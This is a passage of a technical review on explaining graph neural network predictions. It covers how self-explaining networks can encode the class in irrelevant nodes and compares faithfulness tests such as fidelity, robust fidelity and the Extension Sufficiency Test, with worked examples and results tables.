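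Miao and colleagues found that GSAT works well for r between 0.5 and 0.9, and often less well or less consistently near 0. Replacing the random draws with fixed weights reduced performance more than removing the penalty did. Joint training can find the right evidence, at least on the benchmarks they used. With its standard settings, GSAT reached an AUC of 0.987 on BA-2motifs and 0.996 on Mutag, compared with 0.925 and 0.622 for GraphMask, the best post hoc method in the comparison. On graphs made from MNIST digits, GSAT's AUC was 0.834 against GraphMask's 0.731, and its accuracy was 96.2%, slightly above an ordinary network's 95.7%.

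### The anchor-set theorem

Azzolin and colleagues prove that nothing in the losses of several self-explaining networks requires this outcome. They define an *anchor set* as a set of nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. Because these nodes are always present, their presence carries no information about the class. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The input graph determines the label.
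- The selector gives every node either the top score of 1 or a fixed bottom score, which is 0 in some networks and r in GSAT.
- At least one node gets the top score.

The selector can then return the anchor node assigned to the graph's class, and the classifier can convert that node back into the class. Azzolin and colleagues show that this combination achieves the lowest possible average loss over the data distribution for GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and two relatives of GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin.

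Their example uses graphs of randomly connected red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither connected to anything. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the violet node as the explanation if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. The classifier is always right, even though the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

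Suppose a graph has ten red nodes, eight blue ones, the green one and the violet one. In SMGNN's loss, the cross-entropy is zero, and so is the mask entropy because every score is 0 or 1. The loss is therefore just the size penalty, which is a constant λ times the selected share of the nodes. It is 0.05λ for the green node and 0.9λ for all 18 red and blue nodes. No selection of at least one node can have a loss below 0.05λ, and the code has a lower loss than any honest explanation that needs two or more nodes.

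The selector could do equally well with a less obvious code, returning one red node when red is in the majority or tied, and one blue node otherwise. Most graphs contain both colours, so a single red node is almost no evidence of which is more common. The selector has counted the nodes, and the explanation shows only the result. This is prediction-based encoding, and it would be much harder to recognise from the explanations than a highlighted green node, because the highlighted colour fits the label.

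The codes are also arbitrary, because swapping green and violet in both the selector and the classifier gives another perfect network that highlights the same nodes for the opposite classes. With ten classes and ten anchor nodes, there are more than 3.6 million equally good codes. Azzolin and colleagues extend the argument to cases where no single node appears in every graph. The selector can then assign a group of nodes to each class or use larger subgraphs.

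The proof for GSAT lets the classifier compare the scores of the green and violet nodes directly, but in training the classifier receives random draws based on those scores. Suppose each draw is exactly 0 or 1, and green has a score of 1 and violet has 0.7. Both nodes are then present in 70% of draws, and in those cases the classifier can't tell which node had the higher score. For two equally common classes, this leaves 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the class instead of none.

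GSAT's noise increases the penalty for encoding the class in the selection but doesn't prevent it. For example, the selector could always keep the green node for one class and always drop it for the other. The theorem's second assumption rules this out by setting the lowest score in GSAT to 0.7, but the actual network can assign lower scores. This encoding has an average penalty of 1.13 bits per graph, less than the 1.54 bits for protecting the house.

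CAL's loss term for the complement doesn't rule out the code either. In the proof, the complement classifier satisfies this term by ignoring its input and always giving equal probabilities, which it can do even if the complement contains all the evidence.

### What ordinary training produces

The theorem shows that degenerate explanations can be optimal, but gradient descent may not find them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained GSAT, SMGNN and a third network, DIR, with their usual losses and with settings that encourage small explanations. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes and falls outside the theorem. The datasets include the red-and-blue graphs, MNISTsp (digit images converted into graphs of small image regions) and film reviews converted into graphs of words. Each review graph contains one comma and one full stop.

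| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit |
| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common function words |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |
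| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole graph |

Azzolin and colleagues based their descriptions of the highlighted parts on examples they inspected, so the descriptions may not hold for every graph. On MNISTsp they also measured how well the explanations overlapped with the digit. SMGNN's AUC was 0.432, so parts of the digit ranked below the background slightly more often than above it. GSAT's AUC was 0.825. The background could in principle be real evidence here too, but EST, the researchers' own test of explanations, supports the view that SMGNN's explanations omit what the network relies on.

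The same network can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. SMGNN highlighted background on MNISTsp but sensible words in film reviews. GSAT found the digits on MNISTsp, perhaps partly because its random sampling makes it harder for the selector to pass a code to the classifier. In film reviews, GSAT highlighted every word, so its explanations contained everything the classifier used, but a reader couldn't tell from them which words mattered.

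GSAT also gave mixed results on molecules. Azzolin and colleagues found that GSAT and SMGNN both tended to highlight single atoms that carry little information about mutagenicity, instead of functional groups. In the other study, however, GSAT reached a near-perfect AUC on Mutag by finding the right groups. Azzolin and colleagues scored nodes rather than edges and tuned the networks towards small explanations, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

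Penalizing large explanations may be part of the cause, because a code needs little space. The penalty can also damage a correct explanation. Tai and colleagues fed SMGNN's explanations of BA-2motifs graphs back into the network to see which edge scores changed. Under weak size penalties, the scores of the true motif's edges were mostly stable. Under the strongest penalty, which also lowered accuracy, changes in the motif edges' scores followed changes in their neighbours' scores even more closely than changes in irrelevant edges' scores did. Tuning the penalty on accuracy alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a network can be accurate and still use a code.

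Azzolin and colleagues also show that someone who controls the training can deliberately make a network produce misleading explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

### What each remedy rules out

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector pays a penalty of

max(0, cross-entropy on S − cross-entropy on the complement + h),

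where h is the margin by which the selected words should be more informative. If the selector uses punctuation as a code, both cross-entropies can be zero, because the evidence is still in the complement. The penalty is then h. If all the evidence is in S and nothing in the complement reveals the class, the second cross-entropy is 1 bit for two balanced classes, and the penalty is zero for any h up to 1. Unlike CAL's complement classifier, this third network is an adversary that improves by finding leftover evidence, so ignoring its input does not help it.

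In the beer reviews, annotators had also marked 68% of the words highlighted by the selector that predicts the label first. Adding the adversary raised this share to 86% and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. In a harder version with reviews of appearance alone, a classifier that saw only the unselected words was right 85.8% of the time without the adversary and 73.6% with it, so a good deal of evidence still remained outside the explanation.

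Complement control ensures that S contains the evidence, but the classifier may not use it. If S contains both the relevant words and a comma that stands for the class, the classifier can still rely on the comma. A size limit makes this harder by leaving less room for the comma.

Jethani and colleagues instead prevent the classifier from learning the code by training it on randomly chosen features, keeping each with probability 0.5 regardless of the input. The choice of features then carries no information about the class during training. They use this classifier, called EVAL-X, to test explanations, and also to train a new selector in a method called REAL-X. EVAL-X is the separate classifier that revealed the problem with L2X's single-pixel explanations. A new classifier trained on the selector's own output would not have revealed it, because it would have learned the code too.

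On MNIST, REAL-X's selections gave an accuracy of 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the explanations that four methods produced for 50 chest X-rays. They almost always ranked REAL-X first, giving it an average rank of 1.08, against 3.57 for L2X. On three synthetic datasets with a feature that acts as a switch, REAL-X always selected the switch, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

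But that result depends on how many features the selector may choose, and the example with two bits and a switch shows why. The table gives the cross-entropy in bits for a classifier trained on the selector's output and for one trained on random subsets. The last column adds a penalty on encoding, explained below.

| Selection | Jointly trained classifier | Random-subset classifier | Random-subset classifier plus encoding penalty |
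|---|---|---|---|
| Always the switch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Always the left bit | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| The bit that matters | 0.469 | 0.637 | 3.573 |
| The switch and the bit that matters | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

Including the switch doesn't improve the jointly trained classifier's predictions, so a size penalty removes it from the explanation. The random-subset classifier assigns the label a probability of 0.7, but the true probability given the selector's choice is 0.9. This mismatch adds 0.168 bits to the cross-entropy. Including the switch removes the mismatch, so the best explanation overall under this classifier is the complete one. But if the selector may choose only one feature, the bit that matters gives the lowest cross-entropy under both classifiers, so the selector's choice still encodes the switch.

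Puli and colleagues observed this in practice. They tested REAL-X on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When it could select only one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal on every image and never the colour patch.

They propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts α times the amount of encoding from the EVAL-X score. (This α is separate from the one in the information bottleneck.) The amount of encoding is the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected values. It is 0.147 bits for the bit that matters and zero for the other three selections. The last column of the table uses their setting of α = 20, with the signs reversed so that lower is better, and the encoding explanation now scores worst.

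This standard is severe because it ranks "always the switch", which gives no information about the label, above an explanation that always picks out the right bit. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some value of α ranks them correctly. That value depends on the pair, and an explanation that encodes only slightly may need a very large α, so no single value works for every pair. Trained networks also have to estimate the amount of encoding, and their errors can penalise a sound explanation.

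| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with the frozen model | Codes that a classifier would have to learn | Fragments that the model happens to classify as the code requires |
| An adversary on the complement | Leaving most of the evidence outside S | A code inside S alongside the evidence |
| Training on random subsets | Learning the selector's code | Hiding a switch when S has to be small |
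| A penalty on encoding | Ranking a strongly encoding explanation first | Fixed selections that say little, and errors in the estimate |

The last two remedies come from work on tabular data, images and text, and random subsets are harder to use on graphs. If each edge has a 50% chance of selection, all six edges of a house are selected in only one draw in 64 on average, and those draws usually also include about half of the surrounding graph. The classifier would therefore rarely train on a complete house and almost never on a house by itself, so its output on a small explanation with no extra edges could again be unreliable.

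## Testing a finished explanation

None of these remedies rules out every bad explanation, so a user still has to test the result. Most tests change part of the graph and check whether the prediction responds as it should. They need only the network's output, so they work on both frozen and self-explaining networks. In a self-explaining network, each changed graph goes through both the selector and the classifier, and f here denotes the two combined.

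### Keeping the subgraph, then removing it

The two cheapest tests take one extra run of the network each. One feeds it S alone, and the other feeds it the complement:

Fid− = q(ŷ|G) − q(ŷ|S),

Fid+ = q(ŷ|G) − q(ŷ|G∖S).

"Fid" is short for fidelity. Fid− tests sufficiency and should be close to zero, while Fid+ tests necessity and should be large. Researchers usually report averages over many graphs. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses the true label instead of ŷ in both formulas, which changes the scores on graphs that the network misclassifies. Other versions count how many predictions change instead of measuring changes in probability.

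Here are both scores for some networks from earlier sections:

| Network and explanation | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| Five edges: the opposing edge | 0.73 | −0.18 |
| Five edges: the four supporting edges | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Two motifs: A alone | 0 | 0 |
| Two motifs: A and one edge of B | 0 | 0.90 |
| Two motifs: the whole graph | 0 | 0.90 |
| House or ring: the ring | 0 | 0 |

Fid− detects the opposing edge, which an entropy score would have selected. Fid+ detects that A leaves a duplicate behind, which Fid− misses. The ring scores zero on both measures, as A does, but the ring does so because the network predicts "ring" by default. The empty-graph check described earlier distinguishes the two cases, because only the house-or-ring network keeps its prediction on an empty graph.

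The four supporting edges have a negative Fid−, −0.18, because the network is more confident when given only those edges than when given the full graph. If lower is better, they score better than an explanation that reproduces the prediction exactly, which scores 0. Some researchers take the absolute value instead, so the edges score 0.18 and rank below the exact reproduction. The two rules differ in whether they reward or penalize added confidence, and GNNExplainer's cross-entropy differs from PGExplainer's in the same way.

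In the two-motif network, the whole graph gets the best available scores on both tests, so neither test discourages large explanations. Both tests also run the network on graphs unlike those it was trained on. If a network gives "house" a probability of 0.95 on the full graph but only 0.21 on the house alone, the house gets a Fid− of 0.74 even though it is the correct explanation.

### Removing a few edges at a time

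Zheng and colleagues keep the test graphs closer to the originals with *robust fidelity*, which replaces full removal with random partial removal. For Fid+, it deletes each edge of S with probability α₁. For Fid−, it keeps all of S and each edge of the complement with probability α₂. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original tests, while α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leave the graph unchanged, so every explanation scores zero. Their experiments use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and average over 50 random draws.

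To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues made the planted motif progressively worse by deleting some of its edges and adding others. They then measured the Spearman correlation between each score and the number of edits. Fid+ should fall steadily as the edits increase, so its ideal correlation is −1. With a GCN on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 for the ordinary Fid+ and −1.00 for the robust version. On Tree-Cycles, the values were 0.23 and −0.99. But with GIN, another standard architecture, both versions had a correlation of +1.00 on Tree-Grid, so the worst explanations scored highest. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that dataset.

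They calculated each correlation at a fixed rate of added edges, because fidelity does not account for the size of an explanation. The near-perfect results are therefore little evidence of whether the scores respond to surplus edges.

Removing only a few edges per draw also weakens the test when the graph contains duplicate evidence. When a network relies on a single three-edge motif, 27% of draws remove at least one of the motif's edges, and the robust Fid+ is 0.24. In the two-motif network, if the explanation consists of A and one edge of B, a draw changes the prediction only when it breaks both motifs. This happens in 2.7% of draws, so the score is 0.02, although removing the whole explanation would score 0.90.

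Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that a network may also be so fragile that removing only a few edges makes its prediction wrong. They copy the network and train the copy a little further on inputs with a random share of edges removed, up to a limit β. The test then never removes more than that limit. For a graph with 20 edges and β = 0.1, it removes at most two edges, even if S has ten edges and the chosen rate would have removed five. As with EVAL-X, the random removals during training don't depend on any explainer, so the copy can't learn a selector's code. An older method, ROAR, instead retrains the network on inputs from which the explainer's top choices are missing, and the pattern of gaps can reveal the class.

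The researchers tested F-Fidelity on explanations with increasing amounts of added noise, so the correct ranking was known. In one test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the ideal correlation was again −1. Ordinary fidelity scored 0.81, ROAR 0.99, robust fidelity 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. In several other image tests, robust fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity. The experiments cover images, time series and text, so it is unclear how much the method would help on graphs. As with STORE, it is also unclear whether a retrained copy still works the way the original does.

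### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what the prediction really depends on. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that most faithfulness scores are special cases of two formulas:

Suf = average of d(f(G), f(G′)) over graphs G′ that keep S and change the complement,

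Nec = average of d(f(G), f(G′)) over graphs G′ that keep the complement and change S.

Here d measures the distance between two outputs. A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. The paper reports them as exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both. Fid− is a version of Suf that deletes the whole complement, and robust Fid− is a version that deletes part of it. Another version replaces the complement with one from a different graph, much as MixupExplainer does during its search.

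The result of a test can depend on which changes it allows. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, the same explanation can get two scores as far apart as d permits under two different sets of allowed changes. They also compared three networks on a synthetic dataset, reporting the converted sufficiency score as a percentage. When the test swapped complements and deleted edges, LECI scored 81, GSAT 78 and CIGA 65. When it only deleted edges, GSAT scored 84, LECI 82 and CIGA 73. The gaps between the top two are about as large as the variation between training runs, so this reversal is weak evidence by itself. But CIGA went from last place to first, with 85, when the researchers ran the swap test on graphs from a different distribution. They conclude that a bank certifying its own loan explanations should have to disclose which changes it tested.

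Some scores also ignore irrelevant edges altogether. Take a graph of 20 edges in which the network depends on one three-edge motif. Robust Fid+ deletes each edge of S independently, so the motif's chance of losing an edge is 27% whether S contains only the motif or the entire graph. The 2025 paper proves that this holds generally for both Fid+ and robust Fid+. The remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from S, so that irrelevant edges dilute the damage. With two deletions and a drop of 0.90 whenever the motif breaks, Nec works out as follows:

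| Explanation | Chance of breaking the motif | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| The motif | 100% | 0.90 |
| The motif and 7 other edges | 53% | 0.48 |
| The whole graph | 28% | 0.26 |

The number of deletions must not grow with S, or the dilution disappears. It also shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph, because the same explanation would then score differently in a larger graph. Azzolin and colleagues base the number on the average graph size in the dataset. For GSAT's explanations, enlarging S from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% lowered the Nec score from 54 to 34, while robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21.

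A perfect faithfulness score isn't always desirable, because the explanation that achieves it can be the same whatever the network has learned. The same paper proves that if a network is injective (different inputs always produce different outputs) and any difference in output counts, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the whole graph.

### Searching the graphs in between

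The *Extension Sufficiency Test* (EST) comes from the 2026 paper with the anchor-set theorem, which showed that a self-explaining network can reach the lowest possible loss by encoding the class in irrelevant nodes. Azzolin and colleagues define it as the largest change in output over all the graphs between S and G:

EST(S, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with S ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

The test may delete nodes as well as edges, as long as S stays intact. Taking the maximum instead of an average prevents many harmless deletions from hiding one that matters. If EST searches every graph these deletions can produce and finds no change of class, no deletion outside S can overturn the prediction. Every prime implicant explanation therefore passes. A trivial explanation, the smallest subgraph that keeps the class, fails unless it is also a prime implicant.

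The earlier green-and-violet example shows why the other tests aren't enough. The graph has ten red nodes, eight blue ones, a green one and a violet one, and the selector returns the green node to signal "negative".

- **Fid−:** in a graph with only the green node, the red and blue counts are both zero. The selector treats this tie like a red majority and returns green again, so the explanation passes.
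- **Fid+:** without the green node, the classifier receives no signal and is undecided. The green node therefore seems necessary.
- **Robust Fid−:** deleting edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes, so the explanation passes. The robust Fid+ can't run at all, because the green node has no edges.
- **Complement swap:** if the new complement comes from another negative graph, it also has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the explanation passes.
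- **EST:** deleting three red nodes leaves seven red and eight blue. The selector returns the violet node and the prediction becomes "positive", so EST rejects the explanation.

Fid+ gives the wrong answer here because the classifier does depend on the green node. Removing the explanation from a self-explaining network disrupts the code whether or not the highlighted nodes are evidence, so Azzolin and colleagues consider necessity tests unsuitable for detecting this failure.

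In practice, EST can only test a random sample of the subgraphs that contain S. For each test graph, the published algorithm keeps each node outside S with probability 0.5, then does the same with the remaining edges. In the example, 24% of random draws leave more blue nodes than red, so a change is almost certain to appear within 50 draws. With 60 red nodes and 30 blue, only about one draw in 2,000 leaves more blue than red, and 50 draws would expose the code less than 3% of the time.

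Random sampling also makes EST a poor substitute for Fid−. EST samples the case where only S remains just once in 524,288 draws on average, because all 19 other nodes (18 red and blue ones and the violet one) must be deleted. Fid− is therefore worth running separately.

### Explanations known to be wrong

Researchers had usually validated faithfulness scores against planted motifs or explanations with added noise. Azzolin and colleagues instead trained networks to give explanations they knew to be wrong, by adding a loss term that pushed the scores of chosen irrelevant nodes towards 1 and all others towards 0. They chose green and violet nodes, background pixels in digit images, carbon or hydrogen atoms in molecules, and punctuation in film reviews. The networks mostly learned to highlight these nodes and stayed about as accurate as before.

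A good test should reject such explanations. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any change to the complement changes the prediction, and a necessity test rejects it if any change to S leaves the prediction the same. Each test could make up to 50 changes per graph, except Fid− and Fid+, which can make only one. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. For the last column, the researchers trained networks on the first two datasets to highlight everything relevant, so a lower percentage is better there.

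| Test | Red and blue nodes | Digit images | Molecules | Film reviews | Sufficient explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1–22 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | not tested |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–15 |
| Complement swap | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 35–93 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1–7 |

EST is the only test in the table that rejected about half or more of the wrong explanations on every dataset. The complement swap did slightly better on molecules, but its high figures partly reflect a tendency to reject explanations in general, since it also rejected many sufficient ones. On the red and blue nodes, a larger budget raised EST's rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%, which fits the calculation above. The other tests levelled off at about 17% or didn't improve.

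(The robust Fid− figures may not represent the original test. Azzolin and colleagues describe 0.9 as the probability of *removing* an edge, whereas Zheng and colleagues use it as the probability of keeping one.)

The tests also disagreed on networks that the researchers had trained in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. These are the average percentages rejected:

| Dataset | Network | EST | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
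|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Digit images | GSAT | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digit images | SMGNN | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Molecules | GSAT | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Film reviews | DIR | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
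| Film reviews | SMGNN | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Results differ greatly between training runs, which the averages don't show. In one GSAT run on the red and blue nodes, the network typically highlighted a single red node for the negative class and a single blue node for the positive class. This is the less obvious code described in the previous section, and it arose without any manipulation. EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, Fid− rejected 0.9%, and robust Fid− rejected none.

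EST can give false alarms. Deleting half of a molecule's atoms may change the prediction only because the network wasn't trained on such graphs. A user who has only the network's outputs can't distinguish this from the loss of real evidence. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a missed bad explanation worse than a false alarm. Their check on sufficient explanations is reassuring for coloured nodes and digit images, but it didn't include molecules, so some of the 64.5% and 75.2% rejected for molecules could be false alarms.

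EST also can't detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. Adding anything to S leaves fewer graphs between S and G, so an exhaustive EST score can only stay the same or improve. GSAT's zeros on film reviews are an extreme case, because GSAT highlighted every word and left nothing to delete.

### Explaining the explanation

Surplus edges need a different kind of test. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025), Tai and colleagues attribute these edges to size penalties that are too weak, partly because graphs differ and partly because the penalty is chosen by validation accuracy. They propose Explanation Ensemble, which trains several networks and treats the edges they disagree about as unreliable. Using five networks adds about 400% to the computation. Disagreement isn't always a sign of noise, though. If a graph contains two motifs that are each sufficient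 for the prediction, different networks may rely on different motifs.

Another test takes less compute because it needs only one self-explaining network. The selector gives each edge a score m₁, and running the network again on the graph weighted by those scores gives each edge a second score m₂. The average of |m₁ − m₂| measures *self-inconsistency*, which is how much the scores change when the network runs on its own explanation. In their May 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues attribute this problem to message passing. The selector computes an edge's score from the numbers at its two end nodes, and those numbers depend on messages from neighbouring edges. When the explanation reduces the weights of some neighbouring edges, the edge's own score can change too.

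On graphs with known motifs, the changes mostly affect edges outside the motif. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network gives some edges a stable signal, high or low, based on features of their own end nodes, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings. This hypothesis rests on the correlations between neighbouring edges described in the previous section.

They use the instability to correct the original scores, a method they call Self-Denoising:

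corrected score = max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) m₁),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a motif edge scores 0.85 and then 0.84, while an irrelevant edge scores 0.90 and then 0.40. The original scores rank the irrelevant edge higher. With η = 1, the corrected scores are about 0.84 and 0.45, which reverses the order. In this case, any η above about 0.11 would be enough.

Tai and colleagues tested the correction on four kinds of self-explaining network, all built on GIN, and four datasets. The explanations' AUC, measured against the known motifs, improved in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was on Benzene, from 83.5% to 87.4% for a network that uses attention weights as its explanation. On BA-2motifs, where every network was already above 98%, the gains were at most 0.2 percentage points. The correction adds 4–6% to the computation. Applying it before Explanation Ensemble worked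 better than using the ensemble alone.

Fid− improved in some cases and worsened in others. For the attention network on Mutagenicity, it rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, so the corrected explanations preserved the prediction slightly less often. Tai and colleagues attribute the mixed results to distribution shift and redundancy. To choose η, they retrain the classifier for ten passes on the corrected explanations and pick the value with the best validation accuracy. This raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The gain doesn't show that the explanations are better, because a classifier trained on a selector's output can also learn how the selector encodes the class in its choices.

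Consistency doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. If every edge has a weight of 1, the second run receives the same graph and returns the same scores, so the whole graph is perfectly consistent. The green node also passes when the second run receives it alone, because the selector returns it again.

### Which test finds which failure

The next table applies the tests to the failures from the earlier sections, assuming that EST has enough draws.

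| Failure | Tests that expose it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The subgraph supports another class | Fid−, Fid+, EST | Robust Fid− |
| The complement contains a second sufficient motif | Fid+, Nec | Fid−, EST |
| The network predicts the class by default | Fid+, a run on the empty graph | Fid−, EST, complement swap |
| The network misreads an irrelevant fragment as evidence | Fid+, robust Fid−, EST | Fid− |
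| A self-explaining network encodes the class | EST | Fid−, Fid+, robust Fid−, complement swap, repeated explanation |
| The explanation contains irrelevant extras | Nec, sometimes repeated explanation | Fid−, Fid+, robust Fid+, EST |

Robust Fid− can fail to detect that an explanation supports the wrong class. For the opposing edge in the five-edge network, it is only 0.08, compared with 0.73 for ordinary Fid−, because most of the supporting edges survive each draw. Robust Fid− does better on the misread fragment. Suppose a short chain gets a probability of 0.90 by itself, but the network relies on a six-edge house elsewhere in the graph. Ordinary Fid− is close to zero, so it does not detect the error. Robust Fid− breaks the house in 47% of draws, and the prediction changes even though the chain is intact.

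Fid+ and EST complement each other. An explanation that selects one copy of a duplicated motif passes EST, because that copy is sufficient, but fails Fid+. EST detects explanations that are codes, which pass Fid+ because the classifier uses them.

### Why matching a marked motif is not enough

Many results in this field are AUC scores against motifs that people planted or marked. These scores measure *plausibility*, or how well an explanation agrees with human expectations. A faithful explanation can score badly if the network doesn't use the marked motif, as happens with default classes.

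The opposite error is harder to notice. Azzolin and colleagues added patches to two corners of each digit image, using a different colour for each digit. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to classify the digits while highlighting only the digit and its immediate surroundings, which is usually treated as the correct explanation for these images. Both models reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the validation images, and their explanations matched the correct one with F1 scores (a measure of overlap) above 99%.

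But when the researchers replaced the colours with those of other digits, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. When they kept the colours and blacked out the digit, accuracy was about 9%, no better than guessing. The networks therefore needed both the digit and the colours, but their explanations showed only the digit. If the patches had represented a protected attribute such as ethnicity, the explanations would not have shown that the networks used it.

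EST rejected 54% of GSAT's explanations and 51% of SMGNN's. Fid− did almost as well, at 45% and 51%, but robust Fid− rejected only 16% and 0%.

Validating one score against another doesn't help if both rely on the same planted motif. Zheng and colleagues found that AUC correlated perfectly with the number of edits needed to turn an explanation into the planted motif, and took this as support for using AUC. But both measures compare the explanation with the motif, and neither involves the network. The AUC gains from Self-Denoising likewise show only that the corrected explanations agree better with the planted motifs. The mixed Fid− results leave open whether those explanations are more faithful.
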